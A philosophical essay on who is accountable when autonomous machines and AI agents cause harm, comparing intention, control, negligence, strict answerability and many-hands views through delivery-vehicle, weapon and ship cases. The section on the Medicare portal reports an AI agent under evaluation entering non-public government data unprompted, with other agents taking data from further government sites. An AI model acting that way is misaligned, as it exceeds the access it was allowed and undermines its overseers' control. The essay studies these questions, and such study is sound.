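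In the discussion that Frost and colleagues published, Shepherd answers that the route from the plan to the result must be one that would reliably lead to something close to the plan in similar circumstances. Sarah Paul objects that this test fails when success is too easy. If almost any movement would make the climber drop the rope, a nervous slip is a very reliable route. She suspects that what matters is whether the plan explains the movement by giving the climber a reason for it or merely by frightening him. Shepherd accepts that easy successes pass his test. He sees no difference between fright and reason if both would lead to exactly the same behaviour however the circumstances varied.

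Machines can produce deviant successes too. Wood says that each strike in the soldier's map square results from her will and accords with it. Suppose that the weapon's steering jams just after release, and it flies in circles until it runs out of fuel and falls on a tank in the right square. The strike resulted from her decision and was what she wanted, yet the weapon didn't carry out her order, since it would have fallen on the same tank if she had named the neighbouring square. Her intention must guide the result as well as start the process, and such guidance is a kind of control. The intention view therefore requires some control, though not necessarily at the moment of impact.

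A success can be surprising without being deviant. Nobody planned the evacuation vehicle's detour, but the vehicle took it because of the purpose the commander had given it, and would have gone elsewhere for a different purpose. AI agents often reach goals by steps that nobody thought of, and somebody may still have intended the result. But intending the result does not imply intending the steps. If the delivery vehicle had met its deadline by driving along the cycle lane, the dispatcher might have intended the arrival without knowing about the lane.

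### Harms that nobody intended

Nobody meant the cyclist in the original case to get hurt, and that is typical of harm from machines. A strict intention view does not cover such harms. Its defenders can leave them to other principles or add negligence, the failure to take the care one ought to have taken.

Wood replies with the example of someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter doesn't control where the bullets land, but does control the gun, and uses it with gross negligence. If failing to control where the bullets land meant losing control of the gun, a gust of wind would deprive any marksman of control too. A deliberate act can therefore cause harm that nobody intended.

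That is correct, but she is at fault because she should have thought about the people below and didn't, not because of what she willed. She wanted to fire into the air, which would be harmless enough in an empty desert. Wood also says that the people whose will a machine extends remain authors of "all outcomes" it brings about, while accepting that a person who picks a risky tool controls the tool and not the outcomes. If they neither intended nor controlled an outcome, calling them its authors needs further support, and a duty of care is the obvious candidate.

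Ignorance causes a related problem. In Wood's account, a machine extends someone's will only if she knows how to use it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. By itself, this condition would reward managers for leaving the dusk test results unopened, because the vehicle would extend their will less if they knew less about it. Wood could call them negligent, but the fault would again be a lack of care.

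Another reply is to count the risk as part of what people choose. The delivery company's managers accepted the danger along with the savings, so they had decided to risk this sort of collision. This reply works quite well for people who foresee a risk, but not for the dispatcher who never opened the manual and decided nothing about cyclists.

Baum and colleagues explicitly add negligence. When an agent causes harm, they ask whether the agenda was adequate to the person's role, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks required. The head of the research group would be at fault if she had carelessly left her students out of the agenda or never checked which meetings the agent declined. If she had set a sound agenda and checked it properly, but the agent had turned the students away because the software failed to follow it, the provider would have to answer for it. She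 would still owe the students an explanation, even if she had done nothing wrong, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions, a reason that has little to do with what she intended.

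## The view that people can be accountable without control at the moment of harm

The head of the research group is in much the same position as a farmer who burns the stubble in his field because burning is cheaper than ploughing. He checks the forecast, cuts a firebreak and has a water tank ready, but a freak gust carries the fire across the road to his neighbour's barn. By then he can't stop it. He never wanted the barn to burn, and he took all the care anyone could ask. Even so, it would be outrageous for him to say that the barn had nothing to do with him.

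The reason is probably that he lit the fire for his own benefit and put his neighbour at risk, although she gained nothing from it and had no say. If he owed her nothing once the fire was out of his control, he would keep the savings and she would keep the ashes. The delivery company's managers are in a worse position than the farmer, since they too put others at risk to save money and took much less care. (The argument is weaker where everybody imposes the same risk on everybody else, as careful drivers do.)

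People who hold this view reject the first premise of the argument for responsibility gaps, that people are responsible only for outcomes they had control over. Tracing also bases responsibility on an earlier choice, but some defenders of this view hold people accountable even when that choice was blameless.

Supporters of this view disagree about what such people owe. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that lists five kinds of people who may turn out to be missing after an accident: someone to give a public account of the harm, someone to blame, someone to pay, someone who had a duty to prevent the harm, and someone in the habit of taking responsibility. A theory can identify one of these people without identifying the others.

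### Control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that responsibility gaps don't exist. If a machine causes harm that nobody could have prevented at the time, but somebody should have dealt with the risk earlier, that person is indirectly to blame. If nobody should have acted differently, nobody is to blame, and nobody ought to be. Danaher reports a similar argument by Daniel Tigard, who thinks it is a mistake to demand a responsible person when there is no suitable candidate.

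Indirect blame can extend to many people. Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deploy an autonomous weapon are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does if they knew, or should have known, that its behaviour was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share the responsibility. The weapon's unpredictability therefore doesn't excuse a commander who knew about it beforehand. Miller doesn't rule out using such weapons. Engineers might make one predictable enough by preventing it from learning during a mission, for example, and an army might use it only where civilians have long since left.

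Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem in such cases is a control gap, in which a machine's risk exceeds what is morally acceptable. Baum and colleagues adopt this idea and say the task is to build systems with acceptable risk rather than to find someone to blame. Suppose the delivery vehicle hits a cyclist once in 20,000 trips at dusk, and a careful human driver does so once in 2 million. The vehicle has a control gap from its first evening, even if nobody gets hurt all year. If the vehicle were as safe as the careful driver, it would still hit somebody eventually, but there might be no control gap.

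The name "control gap" is slightly misleading, because a vehicle that nobody could stop would have no control gap if it was safe enough. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on rescue teams that include swarms of machines, lists a different problem, the "active responsibility gap", in which no human is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The delivery company had both problems, since its managers were aware and capable but not motivated.

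This account blames whoever left the risk too high and gives them a duty to reduce it. It doesn't settle who should pay compensation, and under this account nobody owes an injured cyclist an explanation if the risk was acceptable. Sparrow would also reject the claim that nobody ought to be responsible when nobody is to blame, at least for deaths in war. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can fairly reply that respect for a dead soldier doesn't require blaming someone who did nothing wrong. But respect may require something else, and answerability is a good candidate.

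### Answering without fault

A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bernard Williams invented the case to illustrate a special kind of regret, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses it to defend "strict moral answerability". "Strict" means that it doesn't depend on fault. A person is answerable for a harm, on this account, if both of these are true:

1. She caused the harm or contributed causally to it.
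2. She already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

The driver meets both conditions, because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. He therefore owes the child's parents an answer if they ask for one. It can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control". Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know he drove carefully.

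Kiener's argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, failing that, make it up to them or apologise. The driver took every precaution to keep the child alive, but the precautions failed. If he now dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect to the parents and harm them further. So the next best thing includes answering to them.

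Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, not as a proof. David Enoch has a rival explanation. He thinks the driver isn't responsible straight after the accident but ought to take responsibility by an act of will, which also explains why it would be appalling for him to walk away. The difference matters if the driver refuses to take responsibility. On Kiener's account, the parents can demand an answer from him anyway. On Enoch's, he has failed to do something he should have done, but the parents can't appeal to a responsibility he hasn't taken.

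The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and the careful driver has no bad judgement to defend or revise. He adds that nobody can respond to a reason without an opportunity to do so in the situation. Kiener's reply, which Baum and colleagues apply to AI agents, is that there are two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to respond when the child ran out, but he had one earlier, when he could check his brakes and choose his speed. A critic might ask why he still owes anything if he made full use of that chance. I think the reply also needs Gardner's idea, because the driver has to answer for the failure of his precautions, not for failing to take them.

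Machines usually involve many more people than a lorry does. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a vehicle up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes misclassifies a gap in fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the vehicle speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for all of it, and that involving more people doesn't reduce what each person is answerable for. A person's causal contribution may affect how strong her obligation to answer is, or whom the victims should ask first, but a small contribution doesn't remove the obligation.

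This avoids the absurd result that directors become less accountable because their colleagues voted the same way. It also excludes the customer who ordered the parcel, because she had no particular obligation to guard against the collision, and people whose mistakes made no difference. If Dan's settings had made the vehicle accelerate, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later, Kiener would hold only Dan answerable for the crash.

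On this view, engineers, testers, regulators, users and executives would all be answerable for most accidents. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance". It creates a dilemma, because victims can't realistically call all these people to account, and picking a few arbitrarily would be unjust. Baum and colleagues consider this a manageable problem of deciding who answers first.

Strict answerability guarantees the injured cyclist an explanation, but not an apology for wrongdoing, since nobody may have done anything wrong. The person who answers may justify what she did, or admit a mistake and offer an excuse, and she is open to blame only if both fail. Compensation is a separate question. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents, so it doesn't cover the many machines that institutions are in charge of.

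### Accepting responsibility in advance

Kiener (2022) discusses and rejects a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens to fill Sparrow's responsibility gap by agreement. Under their proposal, a military commander can and must accept, in advance, liability to blame and punishment for any harm that the autonomous weapons under her command cause. If one of those weapons bombs soldiers who have surrendered, the army already knows to put the commander on trial.

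If it worked, this proposal would provide someone to blame and punish, which strict answerability does not. But some burdens are easier to transfer by agreement than others. A woman can agree to pay her brother's parking fines, but she can't agree to take on his guilt if he robs a bank, and a court that jailed her in his place would be punishing an innocent person. Accepting blame in advance seems more like taking on his guilt than paying his fines. A commander who releases a weapon recklessly deserves blame for that whether or not she agreed to accept it.

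Kiener's own, more modest proposal is that people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, before or after the harm. One objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by saying so. Kiener replies in *AI and Responsibility* that a suitable person was usually answerable already, along with many others. Her declaration gives people permission to call on her, so singling her out is no longer arbitrary. At the delivery company, a director of safety could announce that injured cyclists should come to her, and they would no longer have to work out which of forty people to ask. On this account, she would owe them answers but wouldn't take on the blame of the managers who ignored the dusk tests.

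### Moral entanglement

Parents apologise when their toddler bites another child, even if they were in the next room and had done nothing wrong. The philosopher Goetze uses relationships like this to explain why people should respond to harm done by machines. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), which adopts the idea, reports that Goetze calls an agent's responsibility for what another agent or entity does "vicarious responsibility" and bases it on "moral entanglement". Parents are strongly entangled with their toddler, while citizens are only weakly entangled with a state that has committed wrongs, because being a parent usually matters more to who someone is than being a citizen. The stronger the entanglement, the stronger the duty to step in and take responsibility.

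*From Model Performance to Claim* applies this idea to machine learning scientists who publish results that others can't reproduce. A scientist is entangled with her past self, who made the claim, and her professional role gives her a duty to answer for it now. Similarly, a developer's entanglement with her software might give her a duty to explain a collision, help the victim and fix the fault.

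So entanglement gives people a duty to respond, which may require more than an explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame or punishment. It seems to fit engineers who are proud of their work, but it works less well for a manager who has never cared about the vehicles and sees his job only as a salary, since he would apparently owe less because he cared less. Defenders could avoid this by basing entanglement on how important the role is to the people it affects. But then the manager's duty would come from his role, as in Kiener's account, and his sense of who he is would add little.

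### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating opened non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI says the agent was searching for answers during the evaluation and didn't open any personal health records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents also got data from other Australian government websites, at least five in all.

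On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for both the breach and the late notice at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he apologised and said that the breach "should not have happened" and that the company should have handled its response better. He called the breach accidental. He said the company had also delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. He accepted that neither reason was good enough. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

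The late notice is a case of ordinary fault, because OpenAI knew from August onwards what had happened and nothing prevented it from giving notice sooner. Criticising the delay doesn't require a theory of accountability without control.

The breach itself is a better test. Nobody had told the agent to enter the portal, and OpenAI didn't find out until weeks later. But OpenAI had released the agent into its tests for its own purposes, and hardly anyone would have accepted that it didn't have to answer for the breach because the agent did it. Whether OpenAI was also at fault depends on what it could reasonably have done beforehand. KBC reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and that this let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. If such an alarm was a reasonable precaution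 in June, OpenAI is indirectly to blame, and it can be held accountable without strict answerability. If the danger was too hard to foresee, strict answerability explains why OpenAI still had to answer for it.

Parliament could ask its questions without settling this first, which is an advantage of keeping answerability separate from blame. It also didn't have to find the engineers who had set up the test, because the company chose one senior officer to speak for it. That solved the problem of too many answerable people, although it may also have spared some of them awkward questions. Liability was still unresolved at the time of the hearing, because the government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

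### Is it fair, and does it change anything?

Having to answer for harm can be a burden even without a penalty. The operator with twelve vehicles might have to sit across from the cyclist's family and explain that she had 1.5 seconds. An equally careful operator whose vehicles met no cyclists that evening would owe nobody anything. Kiener replies that a person can avoid blame by showing she took due care, which wouldn't help her under strict liability. Baum and colleagues add that accepting some luck is part of having a role.

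The second reply is more convincing for the managers than for the operator. The managers chose how to run the business and benefit when the risk turns out well, while the operator watches screens for a wage. If people owe answers because they created a risk for their own ends, the managers owe much more than she does, but strict answerability just treats both as answerable. Its defenders could make her obligation less stringent, which Kiener's account allows for people who contributed less. But they would have to consider who gained from the risk as well as who caused what.

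Others object that having to answer for harm without being at fault isn't real responsibility. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement about gaps to an older one over how important "reactive attitudes" such as blame and resentment are to responsibility. People who think these attitudes are essential will say that an explanation without blame leaves the gap open. Kiener asks them what blame would add once there was a fair practice of demanding answers, and accepts that blame may be right when the answers reveal fault. This challenge is reasonable for accidents, but it seems less likely to satisfy the family of a prisoner whom a weapon killed after he surrendered. Blaming an innocent officer wouldn't help them much either.

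Another worry is that accepting responsibility in advance becomes a formality for getting permission. A company might appoint someone to answer for its vehicles, then keep running them at dusk as before. Cyclists haven't agreed to this arrangement, and a signature doesn't by itself make the vehicles safer. In the view's defense, a careful officer who expects to face punishment and has the power to refuse has a good reason to read the test results before signing. But a company could also pay someone desperate enough to sign anything.

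Baum and colleagues have the same worry about their written agendas and inspection records, which an organisation could turn into "oversight theatre". They reply that oversight done only for show doesn't fulfil the duty. The idea of a control gap supports this reply, because if a machine's risk is too high, using it is wrong no matter how many people have promised to answer for it.

### Gaps worth having

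A doctor has one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, who will die without it. Whichever she chooses, she will have failed the other, and she may feel guilty for years. Danaher calls this a tragic choice, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. He thinks a responsibility gap may be worth having in cases like this, so most writers are wrong to assume that every such gap is bad.

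According to Danaher, people can cope with a tragic choice by telling themselves it wasn't really tragic, accepting responsibility for it, or delegating it. Accepting responsibility builds character, but it also invites unfair blame from people who would have chosen differently. Delegating to other people moves the distress to them, as with the workers who review traumatic posts for Facebook. Today's machines don't appear to suffer, so delegating to a machine could spare everybody that distress. But this works only if nobody holds the doctor responsible for the machine's decision. Much of the relief comes from no longer expecting her to make the choice.

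Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable machines that take account of the moral conflict. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the delivery company, because choosing between a cyclist's safety and a lower wage bill isn't a tragic choice. Danaher also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

A hospital could use a lottery instead, and Danaher accepts that this is sometimes best. He prefers machines when the considerations are less evenly balanced or too numerous for a person to weigh, as when dividing money among hospitals. Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who delegate such a decision remain fully responsible for the result, because they would have been responsible if they had decided themselves. Danaher replies that two farmers who send a dispute to an arbitrator aren't responsible for the verdict in the way they would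 have been for their own decision. He also doubts that anyone ought to be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

Companies might abuse this by calling a profitable decision tragic and handing it to software. Danaher discusses this as "agency laundering". His example is Facebook, which denied responsibility for antisemitic advertisements by citing its algorithm's complexity. He wants organisations to show openly that a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. He also suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm without making any individual liable.

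The remaining objection is that programmers have to specify how a machine will weigh competing values, which makes the tragedy harder to ignore. Danaher answers that designers could sometimes deliberately choose a system that doesn't let anyone see how it weighs them. I think this is the weakest part of his case. It would spare the doctor, but the family of the patient who died would get no explanation and have nobody to ask for one. His argument is much stronger against blame than against answerability. The hospital could protect the doctor from blame and still explain to the family why it used the machine and what it did to check that the machine was fair.

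## When degree, quality and intention point to different people

An insurer dividing a bill and a family asking for an explanation might investigate the same accident and name different people. Whether they really disagree depends on how the degree, quality and intentionality of control relate to one another. The delivery vehicle's collision is a good test because three parties contributed to it. The case has not yet specified who had read the developer's dusk tests, so suppose the developer sent the results to the delivery company, whose managers read them and passed them on to the operator.

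| | Degree | Quality | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Almost none over the collision, because she had 1.5 seconds and needed 3 | Poor, because she knew about dusk but had twelve vehicles to watch and no time to use what she knew | Low, because she was overseeing runs that others had planned and wanted them to end safely |
| Deployer's managers | None over the braking, but high over whether vehicles ran at dusk and how many each operator watched | Good, because they had plenty of time to decide and knew both the reaction times and the test results | Medium, because they chose the dusk runs and accepted the risk but didn't want a collision |
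| Developer's engineers | None over the braking, but high over how each release of the software handled bicycles | Fairly good, because they understood the fault best but had no say in the operator's workload | Low to medium, because they chose to release software that they knew missed bicycles but didn't choose to run it at dusk |

(The quality column covers only the person's side of control. The vehicle responded badly to bicycles whoever we ask about.)

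In this version the views mostly agree. The managers had a lot of control over the risk, had time and knowledge when they used it, and deliberately accepted the danger. They are accountable on every view except a strict intention view, on which nobody is accountable for an injury that nobody intended. The developer is almost as accountable. The operator is hardly to blame on any view. But if people can owe an explanation without being at fault, she owes the cyclist one, as do the managers and engineers.

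### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the alert reaches the operator ten seconds before the impact, with seven seconds to spare, but she is looking at her phone and doesn't brake. She has a high degree of control over the collision and nothing impairs its quality, so she is to blame on both the degree and quality views. She still means the cyclist no harm, so a defender of the intention view has to call her negligent. On the view that requires no control at the moment of harm, she would owe an explanation anyway, but now she has no excuse. The managers still have to answer for the dusk runs and the developer for the software.

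The views give different answers if she was busy. If three other vehicles had sent alerts just before this one, and each needed three seconds of her attention, she would have had one second left. Someone who measures her degree of control by the alert time will hold her accountable for the collision. On the quality view, she has a good excuse, and the managers are accountable for giving her twelve vehicles. The intention view also points to the managers, because they chose her workload and she neither meant harm nor was careless. She would still have to explain what happened, even though she wasn't at fault, and this time her explanation would include an excuse.

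Even an operator with one vehicle might struggle. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) call it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. In an earlier version, Porter and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly do it safely in under ten seconds. Pressing a brake is easier than taking over the driving, so ten seconds may be enough here, but with less margin than it seems.

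In another version of the case, the alert is back to 1.5 seconds and nobody told the operator about the dusk failures. Her ignorance matters because she could have slowed the vehicle earlier in the evening, though it doesn't affect whether she could have braked. If she had read the test results and still not slowed it, she would bear some blame. On the quality view, her ignorance removes that blame and adds to the blame of whoever kept the results from her. On the intention view, it matters whether the managers withheld the results to stop her slowing the vehicles down or an email got lost. If she owes an explanation even when she isn't at fault, she still owes the cyclist one, and "nobody told me" would be a complete excuse.

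On a simple degree view, the ignorant operator seems as accountable as an informed one for not slowing the vehicle, because she had just as much power to slow it. This result is strange, and Shepherd's measure avoids it, because an operator who doesn't know about dusk would succeed less often if she tried to avoid cyclists.

In another version, the operator has read the tests, but the managers have ordered the vehicle to keep its speed near cyclists because slowing down made deliveries late. If the software detected the bicycle and the vehicle kept going because of the order, the managers are accountable for the injury on all four views, though a strict intention theorist would require that they had aimed at it. But their degree of control has hardly changed, since they could always have kept the vehicles off that street, and they understand the danger no better than before. Only the intention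 view easily explains why the order makes their conduct so much worse. The developer isn't to blame for a detection failure, because the software detected the bicycle, but its engineers may have to explain why they built a vehicle that accepts such an order.

If the software never detected the bicycle, the order made no difference, because the vehicle would have kept its speed anyway. The managers are to blame for giving the order, but they are accountable for the collision only on the grounds that applied in the original case.

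In the last variation, the developer hid the test results and told the company that the software detected bicycles at any hour. The managers could still have grounded the fleet, and the engineers could still have fixed the software, so on the simple degree view nobody's accountability has changed. On the quality view, the developer is now mainly to blame for the danger at dusk, because only its engineers understood that danger. The answer is similar on the intention view, because the developer chose the risk and concealed it from the people who would have to take it. On the view that requires no fault, the managers would still owe the cyclist an explanation, and they could truthfully say that the developer was partly to blame.

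They couldn't blame the developer for all of it. They knew that an operator with twelve vehicles couldn't react in time, so they had left the cyclist with only the software for protection. They remain accountable for that, whatever they believed about the software.

This change separates the views most. A defender of the degree view can again use Shepherd's measure to say that the deception reduced the managers' control, because their attempts to protect cyclists would have succeeded less often. But this reply counts what people know as part of how much control they have, which brings the degree view much closer to the quality view.

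### Sums and minimums

If someone scores high on one dimension and low on another, one might simply add the scores, and two cases give this some support. The gunman in the dark room intends to hit his victim but has almost no control over whether he does. A lorry driver who reads a newspaper at the wheel has control of the lorry but no intention of hitting anyone. We hold both accountable for a death, as if the high score made up for the low one.

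Suppose we score each dimension out of 10 and add the scores. The managers get 6 for degree, 8 for quality and 4 for intention, which makes 18. A man who hates the cyclist secretly sends the vehicle a command to hit her. The company's system discards the command, but the vehicle hits her anyway because it can't detect bicycles at dusk. He gets 0 for degree, 8 for quality because he knew exactly what he was doing, and 10 for intention. His total is also 18, but he didn't injure her, and is to blame for trying. One could reply that his intention shouldn't count because the vehicle didn't carry it out. But then intention counts only where there is some control, and we are no longer just adding scores.

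If we multiplied the scores, we would not hold him accountable, since a single zero makes the product zero. But we would not hold the lorry driver accountable either, because the driver's score for intention is zero.

The alternative is that each dimension sets a minimum. The best argument for this is that a single complete excuse is enough. If the operator couldn't have stopped the vehicle, she is excused however well she understood it. In Porter and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she meets all three of the usual conditions (causation, knowledge and freedom to act otherwise), and none of them makes up for another. The account doesn't require an intention to harm, so lacking one doesn't excuse the lorry driver.

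It is hard to set a minimum degree of control over an outcome below which people aren't accountable for it. We excuse an operator who tried her best to stop a vehicle but had only a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, yet we blame a man whose cheap drone found his enemy, even if it had the same chance of doing so. No minimum for control over the outcome gives the right answer in both cases. It seems better to apply the minimum to people's control over their choices. The man could have kept the drone at home, while the operator had no better choice than the one she made.

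Even that minimum applies only to blame. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) points out that some responsibility, such as a captain's for everything that happens on the ship, comes from social expectations and needn't involve causation. *What's my role?* (2024) likewise allows that a person can be vicariously responsible for another's act without having helped cause it. So the minimum depends on what we want from the person, and we can ask for an explanation on weaker grounds than we need to punish.

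### One question for each dimension

Perhaps degree determines how large a person's share is, quality determines whether it is fair to blame them, and intention determines how serious the wrong is. This fits the variations quite well. The earlier alert increased what the operator had to answer for, the hidden tests made it unfair to blame the managers for the fault at dusk, and the order to keep speed made the wrong more serious. On this reading, many arguments between the views arise because each view answers a different question.

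When the operator with the phone gets ten seconds instead of 1.5, she becomes much more blameworthy, but the managers' decision looks no better. This is a problem for treating degree as a share of a whole, because one share can rise only if another falls. *Who Is Responsible* argues that everyone who joins in stoning a victim is fully responsible for the murder. It extends this to a million people who knowingly kill someone together by dropping a grain of sand each, because otherwise the crime would go unaccounted for. The stoning example is convincing, but the sand example is harder to accept, and neither closely resembles the case of the company and the developer, who were not trying to hurt anyone together.

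Compensation, however, does have to be divided among the parties. If the cyclist's losses come to £90,000, she should get £90,000 in total, not £90,000 from each of three parties. Degree of control is therefore more useful for dividing compensation than for dividing blame.

The quality of control affects how bad conduct is, as well as whether blame is fair. It would be fair to blame a company that ran vehicles at dusk after hearing a few complaints, but a company that did so after reading in a report that the software missed one bicycle in three would be acting worse, because it knew more about the danger. How bad conduct is also depends on more than intention. Most people would think less badly of a manager who has a vehicle splash a rival courier, though he intends all the harm he does, than of managers who knowingly risk maiming strangers to save on wages.

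So the three questions are a good guide to what each dimension mostly does, but the dimensions overlap. A practical difficulty also remains, because an accident can have very many contributors.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands made it difficult to blame any one person for the Therac-25 overdoses. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes this problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

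Suppose a better-run fleet gives its operators 4.5 seconds' warning, and they need 3. A sensor supplier, a software developer, a mobile network and the delivery company each make a small change that delays the alert by 0.6 seconds. One or two of these changes would have left the operator enough time, but all four leave only 2.1 seconds, and a cyclist gets hurt. If any one of the four had refused, the operator would have had 2.7 seconds, which is still too little. So none of them could have prevented the collision alone, and each can truthfully say that its change would have been harmless by itself.

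Porter and colleagues would still count all four changes as causes. They use a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Any three of the delays are sufficient, but two are not, so each delay is a necessary element of such a set. Whether anyone is to blame is a separate question, which depends on whether somebody had the job of adding up the delays. If the delivery company had that job and didn't do it, the company is at fault. If nobody had it, there may be what van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, call a gap in the distribution of responsibility.

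Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", in which several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from "fragmented" responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The four delays could be a void. Responsibility for the original collision is fragmented, because the managers answer for the hour and the workload, and the engineers for the software. The cyclist therefore has to deal with several people, which is awkward but much better than having nobody to deal with.

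Two common responses are to make whoever is at the top answer for everything and to hold the whole group responsible. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to look at what each person caused and willed. According to a review of his later book, *Restoring Responsibility*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he gives most of the responsibility to those who design institutions but some to junior staff, whom he judges by what an average official could have achieved in the same circumstances. The operator with 1.5 seconds meets that standard, since an average operator would have hit the cyclist too.

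### The nearest human

People don't always look so far up the organisation. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human can be blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve opened as it should but then jammed, letting cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.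 The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe where the accident began, but chose not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline, but it was not referring to the managers.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news outlets concentrated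 on the pilots.

In both cases, the people at the controls had a fairly high degree of control. The reactor operators could have left the pumps running, and the pilots had time to recover from the stall. But the quality of their control was very poor because their instruments misled them. They may have been blamed partly because it is easy to see that a pilot pulled the stick the wrong way, while it takes an investigation to find out how the warnings had misled the pilot.

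Official rules can have the same effect. Elish explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take control. If the pilot then can't cope, only the pilot has officially failed. The delivery company could produce a similar result by buying an alert that sounds ten seconds early while leaving each operator with twelve vehicles. The extra seconds would probably save some cyclists, but they would also make it much easier to blame the operator for the crashes that still happen.

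Not every accident has a crumple zone. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer, and the technicians had had no way of knowing that the machine was malfunctioning. She concludes that crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicised accident. Her evidence is a handful of chosen cases and their press coverage, which shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. (Experiments on how people blame drivers are a better test of that.)

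An operator in a crumple zone may still be at fault. Porter and colleagues say that the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona was certainly negligent, but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. She could accept everything prosecutors said about her and still object that it was unfair not to blame others as well.

The idea of a crumple zone also assumes that people can blame the wrong person. They clearly can if who is responsible doesn't depend on whom people blame. But Oimann and Tollon describe a rival tradition, begun by the philosopher Peter Strawson, in which practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible. On a crude version of this view, if everyone blamed the operator, she would be responsible, and blaming her would not be a mistake. Strawson's followers usually avoid this conclusion by saying that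 blame must also be fitting. They then have to explain why it isn't fitting to blame someone who had half the time she needed, and it is hard to see how they could do so without mentioning control.

### Several accountable people without contradiction

Porter and colleagues divide a claim about responsibility into an actor, an occurrence and the sense in which the actor is responsible for it. Two people contradict each other only if they mean the same actor, sense and occurrence. The framework uses four senses from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, two of which are causation and legal liability. The third, role responsibility, means having tasks or duties that come with a position. The fourth, moral responsibility, means either being the author of the occurrence, whom others can reasonably ask for reasons, or deserving blame for it.

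A person deserves blame only if they were the author of the occurrence and fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. Porter and colleagues call this "moral accountability", which is narrower than accountability as a whole and close to blameworthiness. A machine can cause things and have tasks, but it can't have duties or deserve blame. The actor may also be an institution, which helps when outsiders can't tell who in a company made a decision.

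They apply this to an imaginary crewless cargo ship. A remote operator on shore sees it is going to hit another vessel, but the connection fails before she can steer it away. The ship switches to autonomous operation. Poor maintenance has left its cameras covered in salt, and its software can't classify the other vessel in time. The ships collide, and several sailors die.

The remote operator had a duty to steer the ship away, and the missing command helped cause the collision. But she isn't to blame for failing to send it, because she couldn't do so without a connection. She may still be to blame for not warning the other crew, if she could have. The owner could have cleaned the cameras and could probably have foreseen what would happen if nobody did. The manufacturer decided that the collision-avoidance system was safe enough to install. All of these people may be accountable for the same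 deaths.

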